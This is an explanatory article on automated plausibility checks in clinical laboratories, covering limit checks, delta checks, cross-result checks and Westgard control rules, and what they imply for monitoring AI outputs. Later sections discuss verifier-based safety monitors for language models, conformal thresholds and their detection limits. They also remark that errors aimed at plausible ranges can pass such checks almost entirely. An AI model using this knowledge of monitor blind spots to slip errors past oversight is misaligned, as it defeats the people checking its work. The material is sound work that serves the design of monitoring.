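# Automated plausibility checks for AI outputs, and what clinical laboratories teach about them

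## How clinical laboratories check whether a result is plausible

A plausibility check is an automated test of whether an output could be right, made without knowing the right answer. Clinical laboratories, which measure substances in patients' blood and other samples, have run such checks by computer since the 1970s. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now apply similar checks to their systems' answers because these systems, like laboratories, produce more output than anyone can verify by hand. The laboratory checks are older and simpler, and hospitals have published many of the rules in full, including their limits.

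A wrong laboratory result usually looks like any other number. A potassium concentration of 4.7 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), for example, is unremarkable, but it may belong to the patient in the next bed. The laboratory cannot look up the true value, because measuring the blood is how anyone learns it. Measuring every tube twice would double the work and still miss many mistakes, because a mislabelled tube gives the same misleading number both times.

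Laboratories therefore check the instrument and the individual patient's result separately. They check the instrument by regularly measuring control material, a sample with a known value, and seeing whether the instrument still gives that value. A patient's result has no known value to compare it with. Good control measurements also don't protect against a mix-up at the bedside, because a well-calibrated instrument will measure potassium very precisely in a tube with the wrong name on it. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) calls the checks on individual results "plausibility control" and describes three kinds of limit: on the value itself, on its change since the patient's last test, and on its relation to another quantity in the body. In plainer terms, these are the limit check, the delta check and the cross-result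 check.

### One patient's results

Take an invented patient, a woman of 60 on a hospital ward. The laboratory tested her blood on Monday and again on Wednesday.

| Test | Monday | Wednesday | Reference interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 141 | 135–145 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.2 | 7.4 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Chloride (mmol/L) | 104 | 104 | 98–110 |
| Calcium (mg/dL) | 9.2 | 6.5 | 8.6–10.2 |
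| Alkaline phosphatase (U/L) | 80 | 38 | 40–120 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70–1.40 |

The reference interval covers the middle 95% of results from a reference population, usually healthy people. The intervals in the table come from a large hospital laboratory in Seoul. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020) published them alongside the laboratory's rules in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*.

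A limit check flags a value outside a fixed range. Wednesday's potassium of 7.4 is well above the upper limit of 5.1, so the software holds it back, along with the calcium and the alkaline phosphatase (an enzyme). The only real decision is where to put the limits. The reference interval is an obvious choice but a strict one, because by definition one in twenty members of the reference population falls outside it. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) lists nine ways of setting the range for Croatian laboratories, including the reference interval widened by an allowance for measurement error, and percentiles of the laboratory's own past results.

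Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai uses two ranges for each test. In *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) derived both from 113,956 of the hospital's past reports. The limit-check range runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, and a wider "extreme value" range runs from the 0.1th to the 99.9th. For albumin, the main protein in blood plasma, the narrower range is 29–48 grams per litre and the wider is 19–51. Neither check can detect an incorrect result that falls within its range.

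A value outside the limits may be impossible or merely alarming, and laboratories must treat the two differently. A sodium of 14 mmol/L is impossible in a living patient and probably reflects a misplaced decimal point. A potassium of 7.4 mmol/L is possible and can stop the heart. Laboratories call such a result a critical value because, if true, it indicates immediate danger to life. *Critical insights* traces the idea to George Lundberg in 1972. Rimac and colleagues recommend that software never release a critical value automatically, and that a person review it and report it to the clinician at once. *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* describes a hospital in Palma de Mallorca that telephones the result when glucose falls below 2.2 or rises above 25 mmol/L. A laboratory that discarded such values as implausible would lose the results that matter most.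 A limit check can identify a potassium of 7.4 as unusual, but it cannot determine whether the patient is in danger or the tube is spoiled.

### Comparing a result with the patient's last one

A delta check flags a result that differs too much from the same patient's previous result. *Post-analytical laboratory work* (Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues, 2019) gives four formulas that laboratories use to express the difference. If a patient's result rises from 4.2 to 7.4 mmol/L in two days, the absolute change is the current value minus the previous one, or 3.2 mmol/L. The percentage change is the absolute change divided by the previous value, or 76%. Dividing either figure by the time between the tests gives a rate of change, which is 1.6 mmol/L per day or 38% per day.

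The choice of measure depends on the substance. Rimac and colleagues suggest absolute differences for electrolytes such as sodium and potassium, which the body keeps within a narrow range, and percentages for enzymes, which can rise several-fold in illness. They prefer a rate when the speed of change matters medically, as when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, rises quickly in acute kidney injury. The invented patient's potassium fails on any of these measures. The Seoul laboratory allows its inpatients a change of 1.2 mmol/L. Çanakkale Onsekiz Mart University Hospital in Türkiye allows 14.4%, according to its complete rules in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026).

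A figure like 14.4% comes from a formula, the reference change value (RCV). It gives the smallest percentage difference between two results that is unlikely to arise from ordinary variation alone:

RCV = √2 × z × √(CVa² + CVi²)

CVa is the analytical variation, the scatter in the instrument's readings when it measures the same control material repeatedly. It is written as a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average) in percent of the mean. CVi is the within-subject biological variation, the natural fluctuation of the substance around a person's own set point. The two sources of scatter are independent, so their squares add. The factor √2 is there because a difference involves two results, each with its own scatter. The value of z sets how rare a change must be before the laboratory counts it as notable. With z = 1.96, about 5% of patients whose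 condition has not changed will exceed the limit by chance, in either direction, and with z = 2.58 about 1% will.

For potassium, Hong and colleagues put CVa at 1.40% and CVi at 4.60%. The square root of the sum of their squares is 4.81%, and multiplying that by √2 and by z = 1.96 gives a limit of 13.3%. After Monday's potassium of 4.2, any result between about 3.64 and 4.76 passes. With z = 2.58, the limit widens to about 17.5%.

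The formula describes people in a steady state, but hospital patients often aren't in one because they receive infusions, drugs and dialysis. When Hong and colleagues applied the 13.3% limit to real inpatients, 18% of the potassium pairs exceeded it, compared with the 5% the formula would predict. The other common method bases the limits on changes observed in patients' results. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro took a year of consecutive results from inpatients in Barcelona and set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the changes, which for potassium were a fall of 19% and a rise of 22%. These limits account for the effects of illness and treatment, but they are wider, so they miss more errors.

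Delta checks were built to catch wrong-blood-in-tube errors, in which the label names a different patient from the one who gave the blood. Suppose Wednesday's tube had come from the woman in the next bed, and her creatinine was 1.3 mg/dL. The limit check would pass this result because it is normal, but it is 44% higher than Monday's 0.9. The software would hold it in Çanakkale, where the limit is 17.9%, and in Barcelona, where the limit is +40%. In Seoul, where the limit for inpatients is a 50% rise, the software would release it. The Shanghai system would also release it, because it reduces trivial alerts by skipping the delta check when both results lie within the reference range.

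Creatinine is a good test for catching sample mix-ups because it varies much more between people than within one person. Laboratories measure this with the index of individuality, which is the within-person variation divided by the between-person variation. Rimac and colleagues give 0.27 for creatinine and 0.74 for potassium, and treat values below 0.6 as favourable. Two people's potassium levels are often so close that swapping their samples changes the result less than one person's normal daily variation would.

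A delta check also needs a previous result, and only 55% of potassium results in the Barcelona data had one. The laboratory must decide how old that previous result can be. Çanakkale accepts results up to 90 days old, while the Croatian recommendations advise two to five days for routine chemistry in hospitals, because the patient is more likely to have really changed over a longer gap. *Use of Delta Checks* (Yenice, 2017) describes a case in which staff drew the wrong person's blood. Several chemistry and blood-count results set off delta alerts, but the laboratory confirmed and released them. The patient had no earlier blood group on record that might have revealed the mistake, and had a reaction after a transfusion of two units.

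A delta check compares a patient's test result with the same patient's earlier results. Yenice credits the idea to Lindberg in 1967. Nosanchuk and Gottmann turned it into a working method in 1974, comparing results by hand to find misidentified specimens. In *Patients as their own controls*, Ladenson (1975) used a computer to make the comparisons and followed every test in the chemistry laboratory of a 1,200-bed hospital. After 22 months, he judged specimen misidentification to be a serious problem and reported that the quality control methods then in use did not detect the errors that the delta check could find.

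### Comparing results from the same tube

The invented patient's potassium is far too high and has risen far too fast, but that fits a medical emergency as well as a mistake, so neither check so far can distinguish the two. The other results from the same tube are more informative. A cross-result check flags results from one sample that cannot all be true together or are very unlikely to occur together.

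Blood for cell counts goes into tubes containing EDTA, a chemical that prevents clotting, usually in the form of a potassium salt. If a little of it gets into the chemistry tube, such as on a syringe tip, it adds potassium. *Pathophysiology and causes of hyperkalemia* explains that it also binds calcium, magnesium and zinc, and since alkaline phosphatase needs zinc to work, the enzyme's measured activity also falls. The Çanakkale rule follows from this chemistry. It flags a potassium above 7 mmol/L if calcium is below 8 mg/dL, alkaline phosphatase is below 50 U/L, or magnesium is below 1.2 mg/dL. The patient's potassium of 7.4 is flagged because both her calcium of 6.5 and her alkaline phosphatase of 38 are below these limits. Her potassium was probably never high, and she needs a fresh sample before anyone treats her for it, because measuring the same tube again would only give the same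 result.

A second Çanakkale rule is meant to detect samples that stood too long before processing. Blood cells in the tube keep consuming glucose and gradually leak potassium, so the rule requires a glucose below 40 mg/dL and a potassium above 6 mmol/L. It also requires that the instrument has found little sign of burst red cells, which would also explain the high potassium.

Some cross-result checks are based on logic, and others on the range of past results. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so a report in which direct bilirubin exceeds total bilirubin contains an error, whatever the patient's illness. The ratio of creatinine to urea has no such fixed limit. For ratios of this kind, Zhu and colleagues took the middle 95% of past values as the acceptable range, so one past report in twenty fell outside it. A ratio alert is therefore a reason to check the report, but it is weaker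 evidence of an error than a bilirubin alert, which is close to proof.

The anion gap sits between the two. Blood is electrically neutral overall, and sodium supplies most of the positive charge while chloride and bicarbonate supply most of the negative. Subtracting the two negative ions from sodium leaves a small remainder, which comes largely from albumin:

anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate

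Laakman, Fleishhacker and Krasowski (2022), in *Data on the clinical, analytical, and laboratory factors*, give a usual range of about 8 to 16 for the anion gap. Haber, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating a low anion gap*, put it at 3 to 9 with the newer measuring methods that arrived in the 1980s, so the limits depend on the instrument as well as the human body. A gap below zero is very rare. Laakman and colleagues found 133 in more than 2.8 million samples at an Iowa hospital. After reading the patients' charts, they attributed 63 of these, about half, to laboratory error, contamination or similar problems. Most of the others had medical explanations, such as chronic lung disease or low albumin.

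The invented patient's bicarbonate was 25 mmol/L, so her anion gap on Wednesday was 141 − 104 − 25 = 12, a normal value. The contamination did not affect the gap because the formula does not include potassium or calcium. A cross-result check responds only to errors that disturb the relation it tests. These checks are therefore nearly useless against wrong blood in the tube, since the neighbour's sodium, chloride and bicarbonate are as consistent with one another as the patient's own.

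Small errors go undetected for a different reason. If only a trace of EDTA had reached the tube, the potassium might have read 4.7 instead of 4.2. That value is within the reference interval, the 12% rise is below both the Seoul reference change value and the Çanakkale limit, and the contamination rule does not apply until potassium reaches 7. Only measuring EDTA directly would reveal the contamination. *The Order of Draw during Blood Collection* reports that Cornes and colleagues measured EDTA in 117 samples with a potassium of 6.0 mmol/L or more and found contamination in 28.

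### Checking the instrument

None of these checks helps much when the instrument is slightly wrong. If a faulty calibration raises every potassium result by 5%, a patient at 4.2 reads 4.4, and no rule about individual results will flag the error. Laboratories use control samples to detect this kind of problem. *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software* (Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory in Bolzano, Italy, that loads two control samples on its protein analyser every morning at about eight. In such pairs, one sample usually has a normal concentration and the other an abnormal one.

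Staff or software plot each control measurement against time on a control chart, with horizontal lines at the expected mean and at one, two and three standard deviations on either side. Measurements vary a little even when an instrument works properly, so the laboratory looks for patterns too unusual to be explained by ordinary variation. These can result from random error, which makes individual measurements vary more than they should in either direction, as an air bubble might, or from systematic error, which shifts all of them in the same direction, as poor calibration does.

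The Westgard rules are statistical rules that a laboratory applies together to its control measurements to decide whether to accept a run, the batch of patient samples those measurements cover. In the rules' short names, the first number is the number of measurements and the second is the limit in SDs. The table applies James Westgard's definitions from *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* to an invented potassium control with a mean of 5.00 mmol/L and an SD of 0.07.

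| Rule | Pattern that triggers it | Example (mmol/L) | Error it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One measurement more than 2 SD from the mean | 5.16 | None in particular: a warning to apply the other rules |
| 1-3s | One measurement more than 3 SD from the mean | 5.23 | Random |
| 2-2s | Two in a row beyond the same 2 SD limit | 5.15, 5.17 | Systematic |
| R-4s | In one run, one measurement above +2 SD and another below −2 SD | 5.16 and 4.84 | Random |
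| 4-1s | Four in a row beyond the same 1 SD limit | 5.08, 5.09, 5.08, 5.10 | Systematic |
| 10x | Ten in a row on the same side of the mean | Ten values from 5.01 to 5.06 | Systematic |

The last column follows Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Multirule QC*, which links each rule to the type of error it probably indicates. A large enough calibration fault will also break the 1-3s rule, and Cristelli and colleagues interpret a violation of that rule as either random error or the start of a systematic error. The 10x rule best shows why a laboratory would want more than one limit. Every value in its example lies within one SD of the mean and would not attract attention alone, but ten in a row on one side suggest that the instrument has shifted.

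Someone working by hand starts with the 1-2s rule. If a single point falls beyond two SDs, they check the other five rules and reject the run if it violates any of them. The point alone isn't grounds for rejection, because sound instruments produce such points fairly often. Software can apply the five rules directly. Because the chart measures results in SDs, it can also combine control materials of different concentrations, so two high readings on each of two materials together break the 4-1s rule.

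Walter Shewhart, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, set out the chart method for factories in 1931. Levey and Jennings brought it into the clinical laboratory in 1950, and laboratory staff still call the chart by their names. Westgard, Barry, Hunt and Groth published the combination of rules in 1981.

### Watching the stream of patients

If an instrument drifts at nine in the morning, the laboratory may not notice until the next control measurement, by which time it may have released hundreds of results. Patient-based quality control looks for drift between controls by monitoring running averages of patient results. One patient's creatinine can't be used to check calibration, but the average of the last fifty patients should stay fairly constant from hour to hour, so a sustained change suggests a fault. According to CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, the method dates to an "average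 of normals" that Hoffmann and Waid published in 1965. Its persistent weakness is that the average also changes when the mix of patients does, for instance when a batch of samples arrives from a dialysis clinic. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* (Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that partly avoids this problem by averaging changes within patients. It takes the latest 20 patients who have an earlier creatinine result, scores +1 for each rise beyond the reference change value of 19% and −1 for each such fall, and raises an alarm when the total, as a percentage of the 20, passes +35% or −30% three times running. A calibration error of 15% would not push a perfectly steady patient past the 19% limit, but combined with ordinary variation it pushes enough of the 20 patients past the limit to be detected.

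Autoverification combines these checks in software that releases a result without human review if every rule passes. In Çanakkale, where the laboratory handles around 270,000 tests a month, the software applies the limit, delta and cross-result checks together with the instrument's own warnings and the Westgard rules. If any rule fails, the software sends the result to a specialist and names the rule. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes a laboratory that halts all automatic release if a control breaks a rule or if 24 hours have passed without a control result. Çinpolat reports that the Çanakkale software released 71% of individual results but only 21% of tubes. This gap would be expected when a tube carries many tests and a single failure is enough to require human review.

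### Measuring how good a check is

Four measures describe how well a check works, and figures for three of them are available for the Shanghai system. Zhu and colleagues had experts from 20 hospitals review 20,996 reports, and the experts decided that 1,808 should not be released unchanged. The software flagged 5,485 reports, including 1,366 of those 1,808.

The detection rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of real errors that a check flags, here 1,366 of 1,808, or 76%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 4,119 of the 19,188 reports that the experts passed, or 21%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged outputs that are really wrong, here 1,366 of 5,485, or 25%. Three out of four alerts were therefore unnecessary, even though the software flagged only about a fifth of the good reports, because good reports were so much more numerous.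 These figures measure agreement with a panel of experts, since nobody established which reports were false. Some papers, including Hong and colleagues', use "detection rate" differently, to mean the share of all results flagged, right or wrong.

All three numbers change when the laboratory moves its limits. Tighter limits catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The fourth measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a chosen limit. It applies to any check that produces a score, such as the size of a change since the last test. It is the probability that the check scores a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct output. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures how well the score ranks outputs, but not how many alerts a person would have to read at a given limit.

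Studies of AI outputs use the same measures, mostly on language models, which are AI systems that produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece. The choice can be partly random, so the same question may get a different answer each time. Researchers use the term "sampling" for drawing several answers this way.

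## What probability theory says a check can catch

Some of a check's performance can be calculated without an experiment. This is easiest for the control rules, because the laboratory knows the control material's mean and how widely measurements scatter around it. If the scatter follows the normal (bell-shaped) curve and the errors in different measurements are independent, the laboratory can calculate the probability that a sound instrument will break each rule and the probability that a faulty one will.

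### Two control measurements

On a normal curve, 4.55% of measurements fall more than 2 SD from the mean and 0.27% fall more than 3 SD from it. Suppose a laboratory measures two controls per run and rejects the run if either falls outside the limit. With a 2 SD limit, it rejects 1 − 0.9545² = 8.9% of good runs. With a 3 SD limit, it rejects 1 − 0.9973², or about 0.5%. Westgard QC's *Power Function Graphs* gives 9% for the 2 SD limit. A laboratory that checks 50 tests this way every morning would have four or five false alarms a day with the 2 SD limit and about one every four days with the 3 SD limit.

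Suppose a calibration fault shifts every measurement up by 2 SD. The invented potassium control from the previous section had a mean of 5.00 mmol/L and an SD of 0.07, so the instrument now averages 5.14. The 3 SD limit, at 5.21, is 1 SD above this new average, so each measurement has a 15.9% chance of exceeding it. The chance that at least one of two measurements exceeds it is 1 − 0.841² = 29%. The 2-2s rule is triggered when both measurements exceed 5.14, the new average, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

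Some runs break both rules, so adding these two figures would count those runs twice. It is easier to calculate the share of runs that break neither. Both measurements must fall below the 3 SD limit, which has a probability of 0.841² = 0.708. We then subtract the probability that both fall between the 2 SD and 3 SD limits, which is 0.341² = 0.116. That leaves 59% of runs undetected, so the two rules together catch 41%. The same calculation for a sound instrument gives a false alarm rate of 0.6%.

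| Shift in the instrument | 2 SD limit | 3 SD limit | 2-2s rule | 3 SD limit and 2-2s rule together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 8.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 SD | 29% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| 2 SD | 75% | 29% | 25% | 41% |
| 3 SD | 97% | 75% | 71% | 87% |

The 5% calibration fault that no rule about individual patients could detect shifts this control by about 3.6 SD. If both controls shift that far, the combined rules catch the fault in 97% of runs.

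### Why laboratories combine rules

A laboratory could also catch 41% of the 2 SD shifts with a single limit set at about 2.7 SD, but it would then reject 1.2% of good runs, twice as many as with the combined rules. Random scatter pushes two measurements past 2 SD on the same side in only about 1 in 1,000 runs, while a calibration fault pushes both in the same direction. Adding the 2-2s rule to the 3 SD limit therefore raises detection by 12 percentage points and false alarms by only about 0.1 points.

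The 1981 procedure treats a measurement beyond 2 SD as a warning and checks the other rules only after one occurs. This misses no violations of the 1-3s, 2-2s and R-4s rules, because any run that breaks one of them must contain a measurement beyond 2 SD. However, it can miss violations of the 4-1s and 10x rules. For example, ten values slightly above the mean break the 10x rule without triggering the warning. Software that applies every rule directly will therefore catch faults that the manual procedure misses.

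With two controls per run, the 4-1s rule needs results from two runs and the 10x rule needs results from five. Westgard QC's *Power Function Graphs of Multirules* shows that adding each of these rules improves detection of lasting shifts. After an upward shift of 1.4 SD, the 3 SD limit and the 2-2s rule together catch only about 15% of runs. But each measurement now has a 92% chance of falling above the old mean, so ten in a row will do so 43% of the time. In *Reply to Christelli et al*, Westgard and Bayat (2025) calculate that, for one protein test in the study by Cristelli and colleagues, the full set of rules raises detection from 15% to 69% and false rejections from 1% to 3%.

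*An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control* (Walker, Pearson and Schmidt, 2020) found a much smaller benefit. It simulated a million measurements for each size of shift, with one control per run. For a 2 SD shift, the 1-3s rule detected 16%, adding the 2-2s rule raised this to 24%, and all five rules together detected 29%. False rejections rose from 0.27% to 0.63%. The R-4s and 10x rules contributed almost nothing to detecting shifts.

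The two results differ largely because they measure different things. Walker and colleagues report how often a rule is broken per measurement. By that measure the 10x rule can never score above 10%, however large the fault, because each alarm takes ten measurements. The 69% is plausible only as the chance of catching a fault that persists over several runs. Look-back rules are good at finding small, lasting faults, but they are slow, and at one run a day the 10x rule needs five days. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* notes that a brief fault, such as a clot in a pipette, may be gone before the next control measurement, and then no control rule will find it.

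### The dispute over which rules to use

Whether a 1 SD shift deserves an alarm depends on the test. Laboratories often decide with the sigma metric, which they calculate by subtracting the instrument's usual bias from the largest medically tolerable error, then dividing by the instrument's SD. Only 5% of a normal curve lies more than 1.65 SD above the mean, so at a sigma of 6 the instrument can shift by 6 − 1.65 = 4.35 SD before more than 5% of results exceed the tolerable error. The 3 SD limit with two controls would catch a shift of that size 99% of the time. At a sigma of 3, the instrument can shift by only 1.35 SD, and the same limit would catch that shift 10% of the time. *Six SIGMA-based quality assessment of biochemical analytes* recommends the 3 SD limit alone (the 1-3s rule) at a sigma of 6 or more, and a full set of rules between 3 and 4.

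Current guidance supports this approach, though not everyone accepts it. The international standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189:2022, requires a control procedure but leaves its design largely to the laboratory. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) issued more detailed recommendations in 2025. Westgard (2025) reports in *2025 IFCC Recommendations for IQC* that they keep both his rules and the sigma metric, and ask laboratories to plan how many patient samples to measure between controls. Pradella (2025), in *Internal Quality Control in Medical Laboratories*, rejects the IFCC document as inconsistent with the ISO standard. He presents an Italian professional society's recommendations that laboratories abandon the 1-2s rule and reduce false alarms to a few a day.

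Pradella also describes a rival proposal, to accept or reject runs using reference materials with certified values. He considers it incompatible with the standard, but it does address a real gap. Limits based on an instrument's own SD test whether it is performing as usual, not whether its usual performance is good enough for patients.

Some critics would replace the rules with a better statistic, such as an exponentially weighted moving average, which combines all past control measurements and gives recent ones the most weight. *The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) rule* reports that this average detects a 1 SD shift 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a multirule using four controls with the same false alarm rate of 1.7%. Walker and colleagues know of few clinical laboratories that use such methods. They also argue that the usual definition of a false alarm is too narrow.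 If a 1 SD shift is harmless, the 7.7% of runs that the full set of rules rejects at that shift are also false alarms.

There is little evidence from practice on whether extra control rules help. Cristelli and colleagues added rules for five proteins over two months and saw no overall improvement in scatter or bias. Staff found it hard to follow the rules that flag eight, ten or twelve consecutive values on one side of the mean, because the instrument's results violated them so often. Westgard and Bayat replied that control rules detect faults and cannot make an instrument more precise, so the study had measured the wrong outcome. Their objection is sound, but they calculated their own detection figures, and neither group counted how many real faults the extra rules caught.

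### How common the errors are

How much to trust a flag depends on how common errors are, as well as on the check's detection and false alarm rates. Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong-blood-in-tube errors and 5% of correct samples. In *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of about one such error per 1,000 samples, which they consider probably too low. At that rate, 100,000 samples would include 100 mix-ups, and the check would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 99,900 correct samples, or 4,995. Only 80 of the 5,075 flags would mark real errors, a positive predictive value of 1.6%.

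The same check, applied to 100,000 answers from an AI system that is wrong 10% of the time, flags 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong answers and 4,500 of the 90,000 correct ones. Its positive predictive value is 8,000 out of 12,500, or 64%. This is higher than before only because errors are a hundred times as common.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged output is wrong = odds that any output is wrong × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

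For this check, the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate is 80 ÷ 5 = 16. A flag therefore raises the odds of a mislabelled tube from 1:999 to 16:999, and the odds of an AI error from 1:9 to 16:9. A flag from this check is more likely right than wrong only if more than 1 in 17 outputs, about 6%, are wrong. For half the flags for mislabelling to be correct, the laboratory would need to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.08% while still detecting 80% of mislabelled tubes.

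| Share of outputs that are wrong | Flagged outputs that are wrong | Unflagged outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

The last column shows that a pass is less reliable when errors are common, even though a flag is more reliable. Of the AI answers that pass the check, 2.3% are wrong, compared with about 0.021% of the blood samples that pass. If a developer improves the AI system until it is wrong only 1% of the time, most flags from an unchanged check will be false alarms, and reviewers may conclude that the check has got worse.

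The bottom row matters when reading test results because researchers often build test sets in which about half the cases are errors, as Sürmeli and colleagues did by swapping samples between patients. A predictive value from such a set would be far higher than in a hospital, where errors are much rarer. Sürmeli and colleagues therefore also calculate the predictive value for an assumed error rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the check in this example would have a predictive value of 7%.

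### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

In the control example, tightening the limit from 3 SD to 2 SD raises the detection of a 2 SD shift from 29% to 75%, but also raises false alarms from 0.5% to 8.9%. The right balance depends on how bad a missed error is compared with an unnecessary review. A laboratory can calculate both rates from the normal curve, but scores for AI outputs don't follow a known curve.

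Developers sometimes use a second model, called a verifier, to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, found that setting the alarm threshold as if this estimate were a true probability did not reliably keep false alarms below the chosen rate, even after they had recalibrated the scores. One difficulty is that the verifier scores an answer at every step, so a correct answer has many chances to trigger an alarm. If each of ten independent steps had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the verifier would flag about 40% of correct answers. For the same reason, a laboratory that runs two control measurements instead of one gets nearly twice as many false alarms.

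Conformal risk control instead sets the threshold from past examples whose correct labels are known. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it in a simple monitor, which the summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* calls CRC Monitor. A language model solves a mathematics problem, a verifier scores each step, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first step whose score falls below the threshold. To limit false alarms, the developer collects *n* solutions known to be correct and picks the highest threshold that satisfies

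(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

where *k* is the number of those correct solutions that the threshold would flag. With 99 correct solutions and a target of 10%, *k* can be at most 9.

The proof uses only the ranking of the solutions. Each of the 99 correct solutions is ranked by the lowest score it received at any step, and the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these scores. A new correct solution from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor flags it only if it is among the lowest ten, which has a probability of at most 10%. The added 1 in the formula counts the new solution. Because of it, a target of 1% requires at least 99 correct solutions, even if the threshold flags none of them.

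The result limits the average rate at which correct answers are flagged, taken over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. An unlucky set can still give a threshold that flags more than 10% of correct answers. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps the rate below the target for all but a small, chosen share of such sets. This version needs a lower threshold, so it catches fewer errors.

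Developers can use the same method to limit missed errors instead, but then they have to accept the resulting false alarm rate. How good this tradeoff is depends on the score. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that, with false alarms limited to 20%, the monitor caught about 75% of wrong solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025 that got 10% of the problems wrong. By the odds rule, about 29% of the alarms at these rates would be real. With the same false alarm limit, the detection rate was only 32% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and over 99% on another set of harmful outputs, for which the verifier had special training.

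A developer may prefer to limit the share of wrong answers among those the system releases, and withhold the rest. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that this has an unavoidable price when the system's error rate is above the target. Even a perfect check, which withheld only completely wrong answers, would have to withhold at least

(error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

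of all answers. A system with a 24% error rate and a 10% target must withhold at least 15.6%. Real checks also withhold some correct answers, so they must withhold more.

All these guarantees assume that future cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that a new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. Harder questions, different users or a new version of the model can all break this assumption, and the formula does not detect when they do. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 14 of the 16 tests where the overall error rate was above the target, the error rate among released answers was also above it. Adjusting the threshold as labelled results came in did not fix this at any of the seven adjustment speeds he tried.

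### Errors that look like correct results

A check that uses only the output cannot distinguish a wrong output from an identical correct one, whatever its threshold. If a laboratory mistakenly reports another patient's potassium of 4.7 mmol/L, the check gives the same result as it would if the patient's own potassium were 4.7. To flag the wrong 4.7, the laboratory would have to flag every correct 4.7 as well.

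Mix-ups between similar patients are the extreme case, because a limit check detects them no better than chance. If staff swap two tubes at random, each wrong result is still a genuine result from the same hospital population, so wrong results have the same distribution as correct ones. A limit check that flags 5% of correct results will also flag 5% of swapped ones. Moving the limits changes both rates equally, so the check's AUROC is 0.5. A misplaced decimal point, by contrast, almost always puts a sodium result outside the range. A limit check can detect only errors that fall outside its limits, so its detection rate depends on what kinds of error occur.

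A delta check catches more swapped tubes because it also uses the patient's previous result. How many more depends on the test's index of individuality, which is 0.27 for creatinine and 0.74 for potassium. If variation within and between people is normally distributed, instrument error is negligible, and the limit flags 5% of unswapped pairs, the check would flag about 61% of swapped creatinine results but only 24% of swapped potassium results. It would miss swaps between patients whose values are too close together, and catching those requires more information, such as another test or a fresh sample.

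The same limit applies to AI outputs. If a language model gives an author's birth year as 1832 instead of 1835, a range check will pass the error because both years are plausible. The share of accidental errors that fall inside the accepted range depends on how they arise. If errors come from a process aimed at producing values in that range, the share can approach 100%.

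## Laboratory experiments with planted errors

Laboratories rarely find out which of the results they released were wrong. They discover a mix-up only when someone notices that a result doesn't fit the patient, and even then it is hard to confirm. Sürmeli and colleagues point out that the treating doctor may be unable to say whether illness explains the change, and that the laboratory has often discarded the earlier sample that could show whether there was a mix-up.

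Researchers therefore plant errors in stored results. To test a delta check, they take pairs of consecutive results from the same patient and, in some pairs, replace the second result with another patient's, as if the tube had been mislabeled. Running the check on every pair gives its detection rate on the swapped pairs and its false alarm rate on the untouched ones. *Receiver Operator Characteristics (ROC) Analyses of Complete Blood Count (CBC) Delta*, for example, compares 1,000 genuine pairs with 85 mismatched ones. Researchers imitate a drifting instrument by adding a bias to every result after a chosen moment, and a contaminated sample by calculating how a given amount of fluid would change each measurement.

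Chris Farrell, a chemical pathologist in Sydney, says in a 2023 Clinical Chemistry podcast interview, *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood*, that a computer can generate tens of thousands of mix-ups, while laboratory staff might come across a handful in a year. Experiments with planted errors assume that the untouched pairs are correct, but Sürmeli and colleagues cite an estimate of about three undetected mix-ups per 1,000 samples. When a check flags one of these, the flag counts as a false alarm.

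### Delta checks on a single test

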